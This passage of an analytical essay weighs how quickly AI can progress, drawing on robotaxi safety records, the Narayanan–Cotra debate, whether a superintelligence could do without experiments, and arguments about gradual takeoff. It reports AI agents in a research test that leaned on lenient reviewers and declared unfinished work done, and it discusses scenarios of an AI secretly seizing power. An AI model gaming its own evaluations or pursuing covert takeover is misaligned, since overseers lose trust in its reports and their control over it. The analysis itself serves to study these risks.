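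A safety driver protects people only while paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

Simulation let developers study dangerous situations without putting anyone in them. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This was encouraging, but reconstructions include only the kinds of crash that human drivers have, and a computer may have entirely different ones.

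In 2020, Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, where the streets are wide and the weather is usually dry. It later expanded to harder cities. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. That was far too little driving to estimate the risk of deaths, so the company also relied on the crash reconstructions and on tests of how well its software avoided collisions.

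Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded faster. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and failed to recognize that she was underneath. The car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

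Cruise later estimated that a similar collision might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of even one such collision by then was between 5% and 39%. More driving on the same scale would probably not have revealed the problem. An engineer could have found it in simulation, but only by thinking to test what the car would do with a pedestrian trapped under it.

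Cruise also failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended its permits three weeks after the accident, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars. Cruise corrected the software within weeks, but the loss of trust was harder to repair, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's record

Waymo now has more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas its safety statistics cover. The crash numbers below are calculated from the rates and reductions that Waymo publishes.

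| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Any injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Any injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

The numbers include crashes that were somebody else's fault. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo would still have had 74% fewer than that.

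Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software, not just the current one.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with ordinary traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021, almost the same as its advantage over drivers in general. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon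 University, also objects that such totals can serve as publicity and draw attention away from unusual failures.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, independently checked Waymo's crash record in July 2026. Its researchers reviewed 736 crash reports and judged that only 22% described a crash an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, on that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

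The results varied widely by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. IIHS could study Waymo only because the company voluntarily discloses its mileage. Other companies aren't required to disclose theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

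For deaths, the record is still too short. At the end of June, Waymo was about a week's driving away from RAND's 275 million miles, but at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another. In September 2025, according to the Arizona news report *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit them. Neither death seems to have been Waymo's fault, but the human death rate also includes blameless drivers. With two failures in the record, the 3 in the rule of three rises to about 6.3, and the distance needed rises to

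6.3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 578 million miles

It is still unlikely that Waymo's cars kill people more often than human drivers do, because they would have to cause an unusual number of deaths while causing very few serious injuries. But Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could drive this far before release. Waymo collected nearly all of its evidence while carrying paying passengers, so the public shared the risk of the trial.

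### Failures that appeared in service

In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road, and the water swept it into a creek. On faster roads, the software slowed the car for standing water but did not always stop it. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, all 3,791 recalled cars had the defect and received a temporary fix the same day. One software update can correct a mistake in thousands of cars, so a driverless fleet can learn from an accident much faster than thousands of human drivers could.

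Identical cars can also fail together. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic signals and asked the company's staff to confirm what to do. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) describes how so many cars asked at once that the staff could not keep up, and stalled cars blocked the streets. A test with one car at one dark intersection would not have revealed this problem.

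Some fixes take several attempts. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after that update. Federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations for these violations since March.

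Driving on freeways exposed another weakness, which Waymo had not fixed despite hundreds of millions of miles of driving on city streets. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the company recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because they could drive at full speed into lanes closed for construction. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after further incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no injuries caused by its cars entering closed lanes.

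### Why skeptics expect other uses to be slow too

Driverless cars have a central place in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the products people build with them and from the spread of those products through the economy. A large language model, for example, is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Programmers then have to start using the editor, and their employers have to reorganize work around it. In *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying this last step takes the most time, because whole industries and sometimes laws have to change.

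The skeptics' main precedent is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had done little to raise the productivity of American industry. Factory owners had put the motors into buildings laid out for steam engines. The large gains came after they redesigned the factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took a lot of experimenting.

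The argument so far concerns adoption, and it would hold even if AI methods improved very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world slows the development of useful products. They compare driving with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and within a few hours could play better than any human. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and the driving supplied data for better software. But losing a chess game harms no one, while a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only a little in each round, and the loop took over two decades.

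Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in other work where errors have serious consequences. An AI system may often succeed at a task long before it is reliable enough to depend on, a difference they call the "capability-reliability gap". Closing this gap takes practice on real tasks, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the habits of particular organizations. A hospital or law firm may never have written down how it handles unusual cases, and it may not want to share its records with an AI company. The learning might then have to happen separately in each industry, or even each organization.

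Skeptics also cite the Epic sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of sepsis cases in an evaluation that University of Michigan researchers published in 2021. Across about 38,000 hospital stays, the tool raised an alert in nearly 7,000, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The tool needed a trial, but it is a weak example of AI spreading slowly, because hundreds of American hospitals had not waited for one and were already using the tool by the time the evaluation came out.

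### Cotra's reply

In April 2025 Narayanan debated the thesis with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, they largely agree that AI companies cannot collect millions of examples of every difficult job, but Cotra doubts that the companies will need to.

She suggests that a system could learn general skills where practice is easy to get, such as in games, programming, simulations and the AI company's own offices, and then apply them in the outside world. Ten million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the number of real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. She also explains the capability-reliability gap differently, as a result of current systems still being worse than people at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. If they caught up at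 this, they might become reliable at many tasks at once, without long practice at each.

Narayanan described what would change his mind. Strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or a convincing simulation, would count against the speed limit. He said the best experiment would be to develop a real-world skill, such as driving, planning a wedding, or interviewing a client and drafting a legal complaint, entirely or mostly in a laboratory. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably do someone's shopping, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. It would be "a big shift" if, by 2025 or 2026, an assistant could book flights and send emails well enough for him to want it.

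A deeper disagreement was about whose adoption matters. Cotra accepts that AI may take a long time to reach every job, because the most cautious hospitals and courts will adopt it last, possibly decades from now. She worries more about the first place where AI could do explosive damage, which could come much sooner. Criminals do not wait for regulators to approve a product, and AI companies can use their own systems to speed up AI research without anyone else's permission.

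Narayanan replied that smaller warnings would probably come first, and that society should use them to build its defenses. Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which AI helped random high school students make smallpox. Narayanan said he would rather control the materials than stop AI development, but conceded that he could support "some version of a pause" if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. Both wanted AI companies to reveal much more about how they use AI internally. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if companies were handing over broad decisions and large sums of money to AI.

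*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, argues that the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI is adopted. While hospitals were deliberating over sepsis software, many doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients. The group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions. It also points to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. The company briefly took Grok down, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions.

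These examples show that people will use AI that nobody has properly tested, which is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption. They are weaker evidence against the view that reliability takes practice, because they don't show that the AI works well or does no harm.

The AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. AI needs more practice because it learns less from each example, and there is no obvious reason why it should always be so inefficient. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly teenagers learn, since they start with about sixteen years of experience of the physical world and still crash more often than older drivers. More efficient learning reduces the trials needed to make a system work, but not the driving needed to measure how often it has rare accidents. Even an AI that learned to drive in an afternoon would need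 hundreds of millions of miles to prove from its record alone that it rarely killed anyone.

### The evidence of 2026

Driverless cars give the thesis mixed support. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of about 200 million a year. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 15,000. If its mileage doubled every year, it would take nearly 14 years to match today's national total. The cars have been measurably safer than human drivers for some time, so much of the remaining delay comes from building the fleet, mapping streets and winning permission from wary cities.

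But the learning did carry over between cities. By June 2026, Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, about a tenth as many as in Phoenix, and its injury crash rate there was already 87% below the human rate. If every city had required its own long period of trial and error, Waymo's safety record should have been much worse in its newer cities than in its older ones. The trouble on freeways shows that this transfer has limits, since the cars adapted more easily to unfamiliar streets than to a different kind of road.

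Narayanan and Kapoor have also been running tests that could count against their own view. In April 2026, they and a group of researchers with varied expectations introduced a project that tests AI agents, which can take a series of actions on their own, on long, messy tasks outside the laboratory. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes the first task, which was to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to deal with Apple's procedures as well as write code. According to daily.dev, it published a breathing-exercise app almost without help for about $1,000 and made two errors.

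This counts for Cotra's side, since publishing apps involves many of the tedious steps that agents were expected to fail at. But mistakes in this kind of app have minor consequences, and Narayanan had already said that agents would do best where that was true. A single success is also very weak evidence of reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote that February, which proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

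In August the two reported a less successful test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two good but unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to grade the results. The researchers concluded that the agents could not yet do such open-ended work. R&D World describes the agents' mistakes. They consulted several automated reviewers and gave too much weight to the most lenient one. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in about two days, with 100 hours remaining.

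The result is evidence against an immediate takeover of AI research by AI, though two papers are a small sample and stronger models have since appeared. It gives less support to the idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance. The agents failed because they were bad at recognizing dead ends and judging their own work, not because they lacked experience inside a hospital or a law firm. This is close to the weakness Cotra had identified, and a company could train a model to do better at it using only its own computers. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they will keep testing how quickly better training overcomes these limits. They add that other bottlenecks may follow, including the need for data from real-world experiments.

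In 2026 Narayanan still told Mounk that AI's effects would take decades, because so many things have to go right before more capable AI changes the economy. That remains believable for careful institutions doing work where mistakes have serious consequences, and Waymo's slow expansion supports it. His forecast is much less convincing as a guide to when AI will first become dangerous, because misuse and research inside AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

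Inside such a company, real-world testing may not slow progress much either. The OpenAI model for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's evaluations had missed, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But OpenAI found those failures through limited use by its own staff, and restored access after changing its tests and monitoring. Waymo had to negotiate with regulators and other road users to get driving practice, whereas an AI company already has the staff and computers it needs to get practice at AI research.

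## Could a superintelligent designer do without experiments?

A designer far more intelligent than any person might need much less practice than today's AI, or perhaps none. People who expect superintelligence have argued about this since at least 2008, when Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, attacked "thinkism", his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

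### Kelly and Anissimov

In *Thinkism*, Kelly responds to a scenario in which an AI becomes smarter than people, solves a hard problem in biology within hours, and orders the parts for a revolutionary technology by email. He agrees that such an AI could well exist by 2045, but expects "not much" to happen the next day, because the AI won't have enough data. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the scientific literature, which doesn't contain enough facts. The rest have to come from experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than life, but people have to check them against real processes, which still run at their normal speed.

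*Think Twice* (2013), a reply by the futurist Michael Anissimov, accepts that models need physical checks but denies that the checks must be slow. Researchers could run experiments faster, run many at once, use less material for each, and choose the most informative ones. Anissimov suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

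Those numbers are right in a simple mathematical case. Suppose an electrician has to find one bad joint in a cable with 1,024 joints. Checking the joints one by one takes about 500 tests on average. But testing whether current reaches the middle rules out half the joints at once, and a second test rules out half of the rest. Since 2^10 = 1,024, ten tests always find the fault. However clever the electrician is, nine tests can't guarantee finding it, because each test has only two possible results. The electrician can guarantee finding it with fewer tests only by already knowing something about the cable, such as which section got wet.

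Anissimov's own evidence also shows the value of prior knowledge. In one study, half the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of only 42 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information. But they already knew his face, and picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits. Someone who had never seen Napoleon could not have worked out what he looked like from those 42 pixels.

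The hot-air balloon is a better example for Anissimov. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had all the materials for one, but nobody is known to have flown in a balloon until 1783. The delay came mostly from the lack of an idea, which more intelligence could have supplied.

### Sokolsky's thirty years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that a superintelligence could design a decisive new technology, get people to build it without knowing its purpose, and defeat humanity before anyone noticed. Nikita Sokolsky replied in *Contra EY* that this plan assumes inventions work without trial and error. Some engineering projects have been very quick, such as the jet fighter that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days during the Second World War, but they improved on things that already existed.

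Sokolsky estimates that entirely new technologies take decades to develop. By his count, it took 27 years to get from the Wrights' first work to a mass-produced airplane, and 40 years to get from Einstein's relativity to the atomic bomb, with another 9 to reach a nuclear power station. Mass-produced messenger RNA vaccines came 36 years after scientists first made the molecule in a laboratory. Sokolsky therefore expects an AI to need at least 30 years before it can rely on robots instead of people for everything it needs. Until then, an AI that destroyed humanity would also destroy its own supply of electricity and spare parts.

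These intervals are poor measures of how long the experiments had to take. Factories built tens of thousands of airplanes during the First World War, about a decade after the Wrights had a practical one. Physicists could not start on a bomb until they knew about fission, and after that they needed less than seven years. Katalin Karikó spent years failing to win grants for work that made messenger RNA vaccines possible and later earned her a share of a Nobel Prize. Sokolsky counts submarines as taking 63 years, but one of his readers objected that few people were working on them for much of that time.

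Sokolsky's argument is more convincing about building than about inventing. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, mostly to build and run the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and better physicists could not have made construction much faster. He quotes a commenter who points out that no existing factory can switch to a new product without people to adjust the machines, and that a computer chip spends roughly 14 to 24 weeks in production. An AI could probably shorten these times, but it would have to build new machines first. How quickly it could build them would depend heavily on whether people were helping, and the 30-year figure is a guess rather than a minimum.

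### When the rules are known

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued that practice is less essential than it looks. On this account, a rule of thumb is a description of which action is likely to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment, so a good enough reasoner can derive it by knowing only the goal and the environment. Someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the center square is a good opening move without playing a game. A superintelligence would be better at this kind of reasoning than people are, so it might succeed on its first attempt in fields where it had never practiced.

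The argument is sound if the designer knows how the environment works, but people often run experiments to find that out. The developers of the antibody TGN1412 reasoned sensibly but didn't know a fact about human cells. Ruthenis concedes that people usually have to infer the rules from outcomes, and that practice is often the most efficient way to do it.

Sometimes the necessary facts are already published, but nobody has put them together. In those cases, Ruthenis could be right that a much better reasoner would need no new experiments. It is hard to say how common such cases are, because we only discover a missed connection once somebody makes it.

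Knowing the rules may not be enough either. The rules of chess fit on a page, but AlphaZero learned the game by trial and error, playing tens of millions of games against itself.

### The cost of calculating a material

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal gave the more practical example of calculating any material's band gap to within 1% from its crystal structure. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in many materials cannot have. Its width determines the color of an LED and how well a solar cell absorbs light.

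In this case physicists do know the rules. The Schrödinger equation describes how the electrons behave, but every electron repels every other, so nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. Suppose a physicist divides the space inside the crystal into 10 points in each of three directions. One electron then has 10³ possible positions, and N electrons have

(10³)^N = 10^(3N)

possible arrangements. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, which gives 10^84 arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer could not even store the answer.

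Physicists therefore use approximations. The local density approximation, or LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of an even cloud, and its running time grows as N³, where N is the number of electrons. The GW method more accurately describes how electrons affect each other, but its running time usually grows as N⁴. To compare them, titotal assumes that a 128-core computer takes one minute to run LDA on 100 electrons, and that GW takes N times as long as LDA.

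| Electrons | LDA, growing as N³ | GW, growing as N⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A calculation with ten times as many electrons takes 1,000 times as long with LDA and 10,000 times as long with GW. The top row is often enough for a perfect crystal, because the same small unit repeats throughout. Physicists need larger numbers of electrons to calculate, for example, the effect of one stray atom among thousands.

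More computing time would not solve the accuracy problem. LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two. In a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, the best version of GW was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Even a perfect method could not give the band gap of a particular piece of silicon unless somebody had measured its impurities.

Rough calculations are still very useful. Physicists can run them on thousands of possible materials and make only the most promising few in a laboratory.

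### Better approximations

A superintelligent physicist could use methods other than the two in the table. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) mentions versions of GW whose computing time grows only as N³. On titotal's other assumptions, such a version would cut the 19,000 years to 190. If ten thousand of the same computers could share the work perfectly, they would finish in a week.

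Designers can also avoid what they can't predict. One of Sokolsky's readers suggested that an AI designing proteins would choose ones whose behavior it could calculate, even if this made the design larger and more complicated. Human engineers do the same when they use standard beams instead of unusual shapes that might be lighter.

Machine learning has started to improve the approximations themselves. Microsoft's Skala is trained on very accurate calculations to estimate the part of the electrons' interaction that methods like LDA get wrong. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) reports that Skala beats the leading "hybrid" methods, which chemists use when they need more accuracy, across a broad range of molecules. More training data makes Skala more accurate without increasing the computation needed to run it. Earlier machine-learned methods had not meaningfully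 improved the trade-off between accuracy and computation.

*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) tested Skala on solids, although it had been trained only on atoms and molecules. For the binding energies of thirteen forms of ice, Skala came within about 2% of a calculation that needs much more computing power. For band gaps, it was off by an average of 0.43 electronvolts across 15 materials, which is much better than the methods most like LDA and about as good as hybrid methods. But silicon's band gap is only 1.1 electronvolts, so titotal's 1% standard would allow an error of about 0.01 electronvolts, nearly forty times smaller than Skala's average. Skala also predicted slightly too compact a structure for crystals. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) tested Skala on electrons in excited states,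 which are another step away from its training data.

By late 2026 these methods had not met titotal's standard, but nobody has shown that it is impossible to meet. Skala's good results on ice suggest that a learned method can work well on some materials unlike those in its training data. Because that data came from calculations, better computers and algorithms could produce more of it without new experiments.

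### Mathematics without a laboratory

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. They proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer program checked that each step of the proof followed from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

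The agents ran for about 880,000 hours in total, equal to a century of work for one agent. This allowed a great deal of trial and error, but a failed attempt used up only some computing time and could not hurt anyone.

No experiment with water could have settled the question, because water consists of molecules and never reaches infinite speed. For the same reason, the proof applies only to the equations and does not establish how closely real fluids follow them.

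Sokolsky also argues that an AI could not replace experiments with perfect simulations, partly because some of the problems involved belong to a class that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. In October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described, AI refuted a common assumption about that class, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. The new methods may still be far too slow for practical use, and whether efficient methods exist was still an open question in early December. But the refutation is a reason to be cautious about arguments that a superintelligence could never calculate something, if they rest on unproved assumptions.

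### Predicting and designing proteins

Proteins are harder than theorems because predictions about them must ultimately be tested in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades, biologists could easily read the order of the amino acids but needed months or years of laboratory work to find the shape.

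In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, largely solved this problem for single proteins. The organizers of a regular competition gave it the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, about as close to the measured shapes as a second experiment would usually come. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured.

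AlphaFold is good evidence that calculation can replace a large number of experiments. But it learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured over half a century, and it compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives. No one has shown that an AI could have done as well from physics alone.

Sokolsky objected in 2022 that AlphaFold gave only one fixed shape for each protein and could not handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that attach to them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, handles both, but predicting how a protein moves and changes shape is still much harder.

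Protein design is the reverse problem, in which the designer starts with a job and has to find a chain that will do it. *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes general-purpose models that can design proteins using only reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets connected with cancer, inflammation and other medical problems. Specialized AI models then proposed the amino acid sequences and helped choose the candidates. The laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

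If every design independently had that chance of success, the chance of n designs all failing would be 0.891^n. This falls below 5% at n = 26, so a laboratory that tested 26 designs would very probably find one that worked. But the difficulty varied by target, with 18 successes for one and a single success for another. If OpenAI's partner tested about 64 designs for each target, the hardest had a success rate of under 2%, and the laboratory would need to test about 190 designs to be as confident of finding one that worked.

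That is still a small number by earlier standards. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington was testing at least 15,000 designs for each target. Specialized models had sharply reduced the number before GPT-6, and one of them, RFdiffusion, had a higher reported success rate than OpenAI's, according to Infobae. Such rates depend on how strictly designers filter their candidates before testing. The calculations are also getting faster. Biohub, a research organization, needed only days to run a computer search with its ESMFold2 model for proteins that would attach to five targets.

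Success was usually more common when the models stayed close to proteins that already worked. When OpenAI's models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, about two thirds could still attach. For three entirely new shapes, only 13% of the proteins attached. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce their training data. OpenAI's evidence against this is that its model wrote two very different sequences for the same new shape, and both seemed to work.

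Thanh Niên's *GPT-6 của OpenAI tiến vào lĩnh vực thiết kế protein* points out that attaching to a target is also only the first step toward a medicine. Writing about an earlier protein model in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, OpenAI said that computer tests are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

### Fewer trials, shorter trials or none

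Automated laboratories can carry out some of Anissimov's proposals. He describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. A chemist who tested one compound a day would need more than four years for all of them. AI can also plan the tests. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports OpenAI's first demonstration of this kind and explains that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biology depends on laboratory work.

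Running tests in parallel saves little time when each round depends on the results of the last. If a biologist needs ten rounds of changes to a cell, and the cells take a week to grow after each change, the project takes ten weeks whether a round tests one design or 1,536. A more intelligent designer might need only three rounds, but each would still take a week. Anissimov suggests building chemical systems that imitate a cell and run faster, but somebody would have to check that the imitation was accurate, and at least some of those checks would have to wait for real cells to grow.

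Faster testing also depends on interpreting the results correctly. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 new materials that computers had predicted would be stable, in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists examined the data and argued that the system had misinterpreted its X-ray measurements and that none of the materials was new. A better AI could correct that kind of mistake without repeating the experiments, so intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed by improving the analysis as well as the planning.

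Intelligence therefore saves the most by reducing the number of trials. Protein designers now need dozens of tests where they recently needed thousands, and nothing suggests they have reached the minimum. Intelligence can also shorten trials that are delayed by slow planning, clumsy instruments or waiting for people, but it helps much less when the delay comes from waiting for cells to grow or metal to crack. It removes the need for trials only if the designer already has the relevant facts and can calculate what follows from them. Mathematics meets both conditions, some engineering with familiar materials comes close, and most of medicine doesn't.

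Needing even a few experiments would be a real handicap for an AI trying to seize power in secret. As titotal points out, each experiment takes time, may go wrong, and gives people a chance to notice. Plans that depend on an entirely new technology working at the first attempt are therefore much less likely to succeed. The need for experiments gives less protection against an AI that uses technology people have already tested, or one that people have openly put in charge of their laboratories.

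A superintelligent designer could also know that something works long before anyone else has reason to believe it. People can accept an AI's mathematical proof without understanding it, because a simple program can check every step, but no such program exists for checking that a new drug or reactor works. The designer might be justified in skipping the trials, but people who could not follow its reasoning would still need them.

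## The gradualist case: learning from weaker systems and staged release

People who could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning might still learn to control it if they had practiced on slightly weaker systems first. Gradualists expect to get that practice, because most technologies have had weaker predecessors.

### Why a weaker version should come first

Paul Christiano set out the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. For almost anything people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people want it and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build that version first. Investors also have reason to fund weaker systems first. Christiano reasoned that if a company could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the world,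 and made enormous profits in the meantime.

Christiano turned this into a prediction that economists could check. World output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes annual growth of

2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19%

World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Christiano expected several years of growth far above that rate before it sped up further.

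The gradualists' usual example is the Wright Flyer, which barely flew. Airplanes changed travel only after decades of investment, and ships carried more people across the Atlantic than planes did until the late 1950s. In online discussions in 2021 between Christiano and researchers who disagreed with him, Ajeya Cotra explained how he would apply this example to AI. In this analogy, AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened, perhaps in 2012, when the program AlexNet easily beat its rivals at recognizing objects in photographs. The years since correspond to the decades in which companies turned the airplane into an industry. Christiano therefore expected transformative AI to come from a giant industry making steady improvements, not from one group's sudden insight.

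### What determines the power of a first version

Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that other inventions are a poor guide, because how much a first version can do depends on how that technology works. The first airplane could do very little, but the first atomic bombs destroyed cities, and he saw no general law that would make prototypes weak. He thought that if someone in 1800 had learned that new physics would one day allow a bomb able to destroy a city, even very uncertain physical reasoning would have been a better guide to its power than a study of the first steam engines and telescopes. For AI, he preferred to reason from human intelligence, which had already let one species take over the planet.

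Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that base rates are the right place to start when nobody knows the details. Asked whether a random American named Alice had a fake skeleton hidden in her home, he would put the chance below 10%. If he then learned that she ran a haunted house every Halloween, he would raise it a lot. Shah started with about a 5% chance of a sudden jump as AI reached human level, and he knew of no fact about AI that would similarly raise his estimate. He agreed that "entirely new physics" would have been a reason to raise the estimate for the bomb. But he doubted that human-level AI would need anything so different from the neural networks of 2021, programs that learn from examples.

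Shah has been right about that so far, since the leading models of 2026 descend from those networks. But this doesn't settle how fast the same methods can improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in the discussions, accepted that weaker versions would exist but doubted that they would matter much. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor was nearly critical an hour before it became critical. Its design hardly differed by then, but it could not sustain a chain reaction until it reached criticality.

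Fermi's thirty small piles produced no useful power, but by measuring them his group learned roughly where the critical point lay and could approach it slowly. Builders can therefore learn what they most need to know from a weak version even if it is commercially worthless. Leaded gasoline, by contrast, made a great deal of money for decades while people learned very little about its harm. Christiano's economic argument, even if correct, shows only that people will build and sell weaker systems, not that they will learn the right things from them.

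### Counting sudden jumps

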